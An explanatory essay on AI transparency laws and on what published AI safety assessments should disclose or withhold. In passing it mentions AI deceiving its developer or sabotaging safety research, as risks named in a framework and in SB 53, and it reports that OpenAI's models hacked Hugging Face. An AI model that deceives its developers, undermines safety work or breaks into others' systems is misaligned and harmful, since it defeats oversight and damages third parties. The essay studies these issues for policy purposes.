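California law has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety policies since January 2026. They must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessment for each new frontier model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but none of the three requires developers to publish the test records behind their summaries. For AI used in decisions about people, public disclosure rules vary by country and state. Colorado repealed its impact-assessment requirements before they took effect.

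Readers learn very different amounts from a published policy, a published result and published evidence. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 30% of a set of hacking tasks. That promise is a policy. If the developer then reports that its new model completed 22%, that is a result, and readers can use it to check whether the promise applied. The evidence would include the tasks, the settings and a record of every run. From these, readers could notice, for example, that the developer allowed only one attempt per task.

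### What the state laws put on a website

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a frontier AI framework, the policy document that Illinois will also require. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

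The law also requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. This information may be useful to customers, but it doesn't cover the model's dangers.

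Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps taken under their framework. They can include these in the model report they would have issued anyway.

SB 53 doesn't define "summary", so a developer could write that it tested a model for help with biological weapons and that the model stayed below its threshold, without naming the test or giving a score. The statement can't be materially false or misleading, but the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer must also describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to name them or publish their findings, and it could lawfully report that they weren't involved at all.

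New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it closer to California's law, and both laws now require the same contents in transparency reports. However, the New York State Senate's text requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their framework, while California's law requires only a description.

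New York's more important addition is a power to make rules, held by a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can consider further publication requirements, so it might ask for test scores without a new law. It has opened registration for large developers and will publish a list of those that file. On 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

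Illinois requires the same transparency report, but large developers must provide the summaries in a machine-readable format. The Illinois General Assembly says this is meant to help people verify claims about models. A researcher could in principle write a program to collect and compare every developer's summaries, as people can already do with Canada's published assessments, but the Act sets no common fields. One developer could report the number of tasks its model solved, and another could supply a paragraph of prose in a machine-readable file.

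| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public |
| Results of catastrophic-risk assessments | Summary | Summary | Machine-readable summary |
| Outside evaluators | Extent of their involvement | Extent of their involvement | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
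| Assessments of internal use | Confidential summary to the state | Confidential summary to the state | Confidential summary to the state |
| State's own report on serious incidents | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |

The Illinois start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act gives no separate date for the transparency report, so that duty appears to begin in January 2027, a year before developers must have the framework the report is supposed to refer to. This gap probably matters little, because California already requires the framework.

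All three states let developers redact trade secrets and material that could harm security or public safety, as long as they describe what they removed and why. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules, notes that the published safety frameworks are often redacted.

### What outsiders still can't see

The transparency report covers only models that a developer makes available to others, so a developer that keeps its most capable model for its own engineers doesn't have to publish a report for that model. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but all three states exempt these summaries from public-records requests.

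Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. They set out what developers should disclose about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, some of it in public documents and some in the private reports. In September, Narayan (2026) suggested in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would give more officials, but not the public, access to the reports.

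It can also be hard to tell whether a missing report is a violation. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and leading developers increasingly withhold their computing figures, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026). A model without a transparency report may be below the threshold, or its developer may have broken the law. Researchers who looked for bias audits on New York employers' websites had the same problem. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

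### California's first year

Evidence on how well developers comply with SB 53 is thin, and most of it comes from disputes.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. In its framework, OpenAI promises special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research once the model reaches a "high" level of cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex reached that level, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had released it without those safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had said the extra safeguards were needed only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

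Whoever is right, disclosure was useful here. An outsider could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both its policy and a report on the model. But the argument was about what OpenAI had promised in a policy it wrote itself. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, complained to Fortune that the law amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

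Making a developer follow its own framework can also turn a voluntary promise to publish into a legal duty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which the developer promises to release the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for deploying a major model, which is more than SB 53 itself requires. However, the same passage lets the developer redact or summarise the information, and a developer can delete the promise if it publishes the change. The developer also decides which changes are material enough to announce. Researchers have started to look for unannounced changes, the subject of *Silent Revision* (2026).

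A more serious gap appeared in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California's disclosure rules did not cover the incident, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). This may be because SB 53 generally defines a "critical safety incident" as one involving death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside this definition. Even if the incident had been reportable, the state would have received the report in confidence, and the public would have seen it only as part of an anonymised yearly total.

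OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a tougher law could also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law yields only "disclosure of intentions" and no verified compliance. It is right about verification, since California requires no audit. But "disclosure of intentions" is a little unfair, because a summary of test results is more than an intention, even if no outsider has checked it.

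Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to describe their training data, but these disclosures can contain little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) quotes from OpenAI's short document, which lists publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The same list would fit almost any large language model. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets.

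### The European Union's confidential model report

In the EU, developers report more to the regulator and less to the public. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For the models with the greatest risks, signatories write a safety framework and a "Model Report". The Model Report goes to the Commission's AI Office, unlike the public document that developers release with a model. It contains the results of the developer's evaluations, its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, its safeguards and any available reports from outside evaluators.

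Signatories agree to publish a summary if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information first.

A good argument for the European approach is that a developer can show officials details of a dangerous-capability test that it could never publish, and the officials can ask questions. But outsiders have to trust that the AI Office reads the reports critically, and they have little way of checking. For now, European readers may learn more about a model from the document its developer published for California.

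### Registers of government algorithms

Britain and the Netherlands have public registers of the software their governments use. These registers, like the EU's planned database of high-risk systems, are mainly useful for finding out that a system exists.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form with two parts. The first is a short description for the general public. The second covers who owns the tool, why the agency uses it, how it affects decisions, how people review its output, what data it uses, and its risks and safeguards. Agencies also list the impact assessments they have done, but links are optional, so a record may name an assessment that the public can't read.

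The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, as a matter of policy, not law. Departments were slow to comply. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found in March 2025 that they had published only 33 records by January 2025.

Journalists have found some of the most important information elsewhere. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal assessment of software that flags claims for benefit advances for fraud checks. The assessment found that the software selected people from some groups more often than others, including by age, disability and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained the document through a freedom-of-information request.

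The Dutch algorithm register opened in December 2022 and also takes entries from cities and other local bodies. Its fields include each algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data, human involvement and risk management, and the names of any impact assessments. It held around a thousand entries by 2025, far more than Britain's. But in October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government, some still experimental, and found only 5% of them in the register.

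A Dutch court case from before the register opened suggests that register entries would need to describe a system's risk model and indicators to be useful to a judge. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to look for benefit and tax fraud, partly because the government had not disclosed the risk model or indicators and the court could not verify how the system worked. The claimants already knew that SyRI existed and what it was for, which is most of what a register entry would have told them.

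### What became of Colorado's impact assessments

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have been the broadest American law of its kind. From 30 June 2026, it would have required companies that used high-risk AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like to complete an impact assessment every year. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the Act before its requirements took effect (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

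Colorado's new AI law drops the earlier act's duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to the advocacy group EPIC. The new law starts on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. Companies will have to keep records and tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

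A notice can help an individual more than a report on a website. Someone who learns that software helped to reject her loan application knows what to ask about. But she can't tell from her own case whether the lender's tool rejects women more often than men. The old Act would have required the lender to check this, and the attorney general could have asked for the findings. The public would have seen little of them, because the Act kept the assessments themselves out of public records.

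### Policies, results and evidence compared

| Rule | Policy | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Public | Public summary | Developer keeps it |
| New York RAISE Act | Public from 2027 | Public summary from 2027 | Developer keeps it |
| Illinois Act | Public from 2028 | Public summary, machine-readable | Auditor may see it; the public gets a redacted audit report |
| EU Code of Practice | Public summary if necessary | Public summary if necessary | AI Office receives some of it |
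| UK and Dutch registers | Public description of the tool and its safeguards | Only if the agency adds it | Only if the agency links to it |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No public assessment | Notice to the person affected | Company keeps records |

Two schemes for ordinary software make more information public than any in the table. Canada publishes a department's answers as well as its score, and New York City's hiring law requires disclosure of the number of applicants behind each ratio. But California does not require a developer to disclose how many questions it asked before concluding that a model would not help with biological weapons.

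The need to keep dangerous details secret explains only part of this difference. Publishing a working recipe for a weapon would be reckless, but publishing the number of test items, the number of attempts and the margin of error would rarely help an attacker. The state laws don't require those figures either.

### How much developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies reveal, whether or not a law requires it. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions give each company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover how the company builds its main model, how the model works and how people use it.

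The latest edition, from December 2025, gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100 (Stanford Report's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025)). xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the two companies shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or the steps they took to reduce those risks.

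In the first edition, in 2023, the best of the ten companies scored 54 (Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The average rose to 58 in the next edition, then fell to 40, partly because the index changed. The researchers added new indicators, made several others harder to satisfy, and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney (Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Those two scored 28 points between them, and without them the average of the other eleven companies is about 45. They therefore account for roughly 5 of the 18 points lost. The rest may reflect greater secrecy, stricter scoring or the other newcomers, but the averages don't show how much each contributed.

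How the researchers collected the information may also have affected the scores. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own transparency reports, and the researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025)). A company that writes its own report can point to an obscure web page that a researcher might miss, or disclose something new to gain a point.

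A high score means a company disclosed a lot, not that its model is safe or its statements are true. The index also counts a disclosure about training data the same as one about risk, so two companies with equal scores may have disclosed quite different things.

Stanford HAI reports that all 13 companies share little or no information about the environmental or societal impact of building and releasing their models. The new state laws in California, New York and Illinois will do almost nothing to change this, because they cover only catastrophic risk. A developer could comply with all of them without publishing anything about discrimination, jobs or electricity use.

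The index can't yet show what the laws have achieved on catastrophic risk either. The researchers finalized all the scores before October 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and SB 53's duties began in January 2026. The scores are a baseline from when disclosure was mostly voluntary, and they cover some models that came out before any of the three states required a transparency report, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3.

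## What should a published assessment contain, and what may be withheld?

A published assessment should give readers enough information to challenge its conclusions. It should cover what the assessors tested and how, what they found, how certain they are, and what result would have changed the decision. Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, but they should describe what they withheld and let someone they didn't choose read it.

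### The 28 criteria in STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed reporting standard for tests of dangerous abilities. It applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

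| Group | What the developer should report | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The threat, the ability tested, which scores would be strong evidence, a sample question and answer | Whether the test has much to do with the danger |
| Test construction and marking (9) | Number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what marked the answers, how far markers agreed | Whether the marks are reliable |
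| Elicitation (3) | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and limits | Whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt |
| Model performance (3) | Average or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | Whether a difference is noise, or the developer picked flattering conditions |
| Baseline performance (5) | How well people did, who they were, their time and tools, or why there is no human comparison | What a score of 60% means |
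| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows from the results |

Readers can't judge a model's risk from a test score alone. One of STREAM's sample entries describes a test of laboratory troubleshooting for which the developer registered in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skills. The questions are multiple-choice and easier than real laboratory work, so a model that does badly on them would probably do badly in practice. A higher score, such as 65%, would be only weak evidence of danger and a reason to test further.

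Comparisons with human experts need similar detail. Experts who have ten minutes and no internet will score lower than experts who have eight hours and a bonus for good answers, so a model will look more dangerous when compared with the first group. STREAM therefore calls for reports to state how much time the experts had, what resources they could use and how the testers motivated them.

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report gets 1 point for meeting all of the minimum and most or all of the rest, 0.5 for meeting only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so they don't all apply to every test. For an open-answer test with a human baseline, marked by an AI model, 23 criteria apply. A report that got 1 point on 10 of these and 0.5 on another 6 would score 13 out of 23. McCaslin and colleagues consider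 anything short of full marks insufficient for independent scrutiny, but give half points to recognise honest efforts. The information must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a baseline that appears only in somebody else's paper.

The score measures reporting, not safety or the quality of the test. A developer could describe a poor test perfectly and get full marks, although readers could then see that the test was poor.

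### How the 2025 reports compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before the standard existed. On each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria considered, 16 were at least partly met by one or more companies, so each company could have improved by copying the others. None met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation fully and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion.

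One of the omissions hid a real difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators used their recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling. (The creators published their recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.)

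Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The original chart showed steady improvement but not that the model had reached expert level.

Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably have scored some items differently. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

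### What the 2026 reports add

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, follows the virology test's recommended settings. It also gives the number of questions, an expert comparison and an "indicative threshold" for each of its four tests of practical laboratory knowledge:

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
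| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests and treated it as a high biological and chemical risk. Readers can see that Astra was above the threshold on the tacit-knowledge test only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. This is cautious, since a model that refuses a question may know the answer, but it raises the score by the equivalent of 16 questions out of 60.

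They can also find gaps. A score of 41.36% on 108 questions equals 44.7 questions, so it must average several runs or include partial credit. OpenAI's text doesn't specify which, and it gives no margin of error for these scores. By the simple formula, the margin on 45.37% is about 9 points either way. That range just includes the 54% threshold, so the claim that the score is below the threshold is less certain than it looks.

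Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports disagreement more openly. It includes the scale experts used to rate the model's help with weapons planning, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic also warns that its automated test of whether the model can evade DNA-synthesis screening may reject some valid designs and accept some that would never produce a working virus.

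The card is less clear about which version of the model Anthropic tested. Anthropic writes in the summary that all the evaluations used the final version, but two pages later it explains that several scores came from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. This may just be careless drafting, but the version affects how readers should interpret the scores.

Anthropic and OpenAI used the same virology test. Anthropic reports a score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1, which falls between Astra's two scores of 55.78% and 63.11%, so a reader could rank either model higher depending on how they treat refusals. The companies also use different thresholds, with Anthropic treating a score as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the level that the best fifth of experts reached.

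A threshold is also hard to interpret when the result is very close to it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 improved people's scores in an expert trial by a factor of 1.97, just short of the 2.0 threshold that Anthropic had registered in advance. Because the gap is only 0.03, readers need the margin of error more than the score. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which rates companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk.

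Google DeepMind reports results against two levels, a critical level and a lower "alert" level. According to *BioTIER* (2026), the company placed Gemini 3 Pro between the two for weapons of mass destruction, which gives readers more warning than a simple pass would.

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, vary more in what they disclose. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the testers ran each automated benchmark three times, with a limit of 65,536 tokens per call, and names the three AI models that marked several of the tests. All three were also among the models being compared, which matters because McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI markers favour their own model family. Readers can raise this concern only because the report names the markers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*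 (2026) found that open-model safety sections frequently rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or observed failure.

Disclosure is poor outside the leading developers' reports. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. It found that 96.5% of the scores lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% limit in about half the cases. The study relied partly on a community database, so developers may have published some of the missing settings elsewhere, but a reader comparing models on a public leaderboard wouldn't have them.

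### What people affected by a system need to know

STREAM suits a narrow set of tests. ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, gives advice for evaluations of any kind in *What information should AI evaluators share?* It says evaluators should at least report the test's purpose and the uses it applies to, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits and uncertainty, and any conflict of interest.

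ISED asks what relationship the evaluator has with the developer, which is useful because STREAM has no separate criterion for this. ISED also wants evaluators to identify the kind of user the test represents, such as an ordinary customer or a determined criminal.

Neither document asks for some of the things a rejected job applicant would want to know. A report on a system that makes decisions about people should add the following, most of which existing rules already require somewhere:

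| Item | Why a reader needs it | Where a similar duty or field exists |
|---|---|---|
| Groups affected | To notice a group that the assessors forgot | EU fundamental rights assessments; ISO/IEC 42005 |
| Consultation, and what changed as a result | To tell a real consultation from a meeting held for show | Canada's questionnaire gives points for consultation |
| Errors or selection rates by group | An average can hide a group the system treats badly | New York City's bias audits |
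| Risk that remains after safeguards | To judge the system as people will meet it | Canada adjusts its score for safeguards, but only in one step |
| Who approved it | To know who answers for the decision | ISO/IEC 42005; Canada's higher impact levels |
| How to complain | To challenge a result, and to reveal faults the tests missed | EU deployers must describe how they will handle complaints |

The "what changed" part of the consultation entry is the most informative. A company can hold meetings and ignore everything it hears, but a specific change would be harder to invent because the people it consulted could check it.

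### From a vague claim to a full entry

The maker of the CV tool might publish this:

> We rigorously tested our tool for bias, with independent experts, and found that it treats women and men fairly.

Nobody could show that the statement was false, because it doesn't define "fairly" or identify the version, the test or the experts. A full entry for the same imaginary test could fit on one page:

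| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | CV tool, version 4.1, with the language model the supplier released in January 2026; ranks applicants for shop-floor jobs |
| Question | Does the tool shortlist women and men at similar rates? |
| Test and sample | The tool re-ranked all 2,100 applications that one supermarket chain received from March to August 2026: 1,100 from men, 900 from women, 100 from people who didn't state their sex |
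| Result | Shortlisted 385 men (35%) and 279 women (31%). Impact ratio 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.01 |
| Missing data | The tool shortlisted 20 of the 100 others. Depending on who they were, the ratio is between 0.79 and 1.00 |
| Errors | Recruiters reread 100 rejected applications from each sex without seeing the tool's ranking. They would have shortlisted 14 of the women and 9 of the men, a gap that could easily be chance |
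| Threshold | Set on 2 March 2026, before the test: customers may use automatic rejection only if the lower end of the interval is at least 0.80 |
| Decision | Threshold not met. Automatic rejection stays off, and a recruiter reads every application |
| Consultation | Twelve past applicants and a carers' charity. They objected to the penalty for employment gaps, and the company removed it before the test |
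| Assessor | An outside firm, which the company chose and paid a fixed fee. It received the raw data and recomputed every figure |
| Limits | One employer and one type of job. Only 31 applicants mentioned a disability, too few for a useful ratio |
| Remaining risk | Recruiters may trust a low ranking without reading the application carefully |
| Approved by | The company's chief product officer, 12 October 2026 |
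| Complaints | Applicants can ask for a second recruiter to read their application within ten working days |
| Next review | 12 April 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes the language model |

The ratio of 0.89 is above the usual American rule of thumb of 0.8, so a company that published only the ratio could have presented it as a pass. But the result fails the company's own rule, because the sample is too small to rule out a ratio of 0.78. The entry alone gives a reader enough information to argue that this rule is too strict or that the assessor is too dependent on the company.

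Disclosing when the company set its threshold prevents it from choosing one that fits the result. *MERCI Cards* (2026), which proposes a reporting format for AI in high-stakes fields, describes a test system that averaged 0.92. The developers had not set minimum scores in advance, and they recorded this as a shortcoming. If they had required at least 0.80 on every part of the test, the system would have failed two parts. Their card records no release.

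An outside assessor can also publish the limits of its own work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that has released reports on OpenAI's models separately from the company, said in its GPT-5.5 report that it had not systematically tested how hard the safeguards were to get around. A buyer told only that the model had been "independently assessed" might have assumed that this testing had been done.

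### Four reasons to withhold something

**Security** is the most serious. A report that explains how testers got past a model's safeguards could serve as instructions for attackers. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biological tests into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, sample tasks, headline results and limitations |
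| 2 | Trusted governments, researchers, suppliers and other developers | Full threat scenarios, detailed methods and results, and how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | Only those who need it to deal with the risk | Specific weaknesses that attackers could use, training data and private test sets |

The disclosure tier for a piece of information can depend on the test result. Naming the model tested is normally harmless, but not if the test found an easy way to make that model design a pathogen. The name could move to a wider tier once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set time such as 12 months.

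Some experts the industry group consulted would require developers to disclose more when they claim that a model *can't* do something dangerous. This makes sense, because the details are less useful to an attacker if the claim is true, and outsiders need them most if it is false. However, readers shouldn't then treat missing details as neutral, because if developers explain reassuring results fully and alarming ones briefly, the published record will make the tests look better than they were.

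**Trade secrets** mostly concern elicitation, the methods testers use to enhance a model. Many of the experts wanted developers to publish these methods, but there was no consensus, so the Frontier Model Forum put them in the second tier. It suggests that developers could still publish the hours spent or the general approach. STREAM is stricter and asks for prompts, tools, sampling settings and limits. If parts of this are sensitive, the developer can instead give them to an independent body, which confirms in the report that the work was sound. STREAM's position is better, because a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard, and a count of hours doesn't show what they tried.

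**Privacy** limits how finely a company can break down its published results. If only three applicants mentioned a disability and the tool rejected all three, a table for a single shop could identify them. Removing that row isn't always enough, because a reader may be able to recover it by subtracting the other rows from the total. The company can combine small groups or time periods in the published table and let the assessor examine the full one.

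**Contamination** is the leak of test questions into training data. To prevent it, ISED recommends that evaluators withhold a large proportion of a test. Publishing a single sample question with the dangerous words blacked out poses much less risk. In STREAM's example, the developer removes the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keeps the question's structure, and notes that the question is of about average difficulty. None of the four reasons justifies omitting the number of questions, the margin of error or the name of the person who approved the release.

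### Who should see the full text

Illinois requires a developer that redacts its published audit report to describe the character of each redaction and justify it "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A note reading "Removed: security" arguably meets this requirement. A better note would be "Removed: two paragraphs on a method of bypassing the biology filter, which we fixed in May. The auditor read them and agrees that they don't affect the conclusion."

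DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. An official who suspects that a company has labelled an embarrassing failure a trade secret would therefore have to argue this without having read the redacted passage.

State officials should be able to read the full report, but there are good reasons not to send them a copy of every one. Each copy can leak, a small agency may have weaker security than the developer, and a public-records request could lead to a fight over release. A developer that expects a leak may also tell its auditor less. Officials could instead read the report at the developer's offices or on a secure computer without taking a copy, as Illinois already lets developers require of auditors. This would take little extra effort, since the developer must keep the original anyway.

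Confirmation by an independent body is a useful substitute only if that body describes what it saw. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, they can use the model but learn almost nothing about it, and at the highest, they can examine its internal workings and receive comprehensive information. Stating the access level beside each outside finding would help readers judge how much weight to give it. In the Astra report, the UK's AI Security Institute shows how to describe the limits of an assessment in plain words. It says that it had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model as an agent, and it makes no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall.

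### Does publication change what companies do?

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known test of disclosure, but the evidence about them can easily mislead. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers took notice of the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. These findings were a standard argument for disclosure for years.

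Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and no longer found that the grades reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading had the same drop in illness. This removes the main evidence that the grades made people healthier, but it doesn't prove that grades never work.

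Grades can also become uninformative. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and that a restaurant's score in New York poorly predicted its next one. Grades don't help a customer choose between two restaurants that both have an A, just as the conclusions of two AI reports don't help a buyer choose between systems if both are "low risk".

The evidence from drinking water is more encouraging. From 1998, larger American water suppliers had to mail their customers an annual report on water quality. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, estimated that this requirement reduced violations by 30% to 44% among larger suppliers in Massachusetts. Customers couldn't switch supplier, so the reports probably worked through embarrassment or political pressure. People often can't go elsewhere either when a bank or benefits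 office uses AI to assess them.

But some of those suppliers also improved their figures without improving the water. *Sampling Out* (2009), by the same researchers and Jessoe, found that suppliers took extra samples to avoid violations. Under the rule for larger systems, no more than 5% of a month's samples could contain certain bacteria. Three bad samples out of 50 is 6%, a violation, but 20 more samples, all clean, would lower the rate to 4.3%. An AI developer can do the same by adding easy questions to a safety test, so a report should state how many questions the test used and when the developer chose them.

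Companies may also change whom they serve. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove and colleagues (2003) studied public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. They concluded that hospitals and surgeons had responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse as a result. The maker of a CV tool could similarly improve its published ratio by selling only to employers whose applicants are easy to rank.

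Readers are most likely to use a disclosure when it reaches them before they decide, compares the options on the same measure, and lets them act on a bad result. A window grade meets the first two conditions if the grades vary. Anthropic's report is more than 200 pages long, and few buyers will read it before signing a contract. Specialists will read it, and they can respond by publishing criticism or warning a regulator. OpenAI's move to the harder version of the virology test is consistent with specialists having that kind of influence, although the company may have had other reasons.

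Companies are more likely to polish a disclosure when they choose the measure themselves, when improving the figure is easier than improving the product, and when nobody repeats the test. *EvalCards* (2025) argues that reporting should not be "a marketing exercise" and calls for studies of how well readers understand reports and how much work it takes to write them. A short summary would suit buyers, with the full entry available for specialists. The summary should include the worst important result as well as the average, because the average is the figure a company can most easily improve without helping the people its system treats worst.
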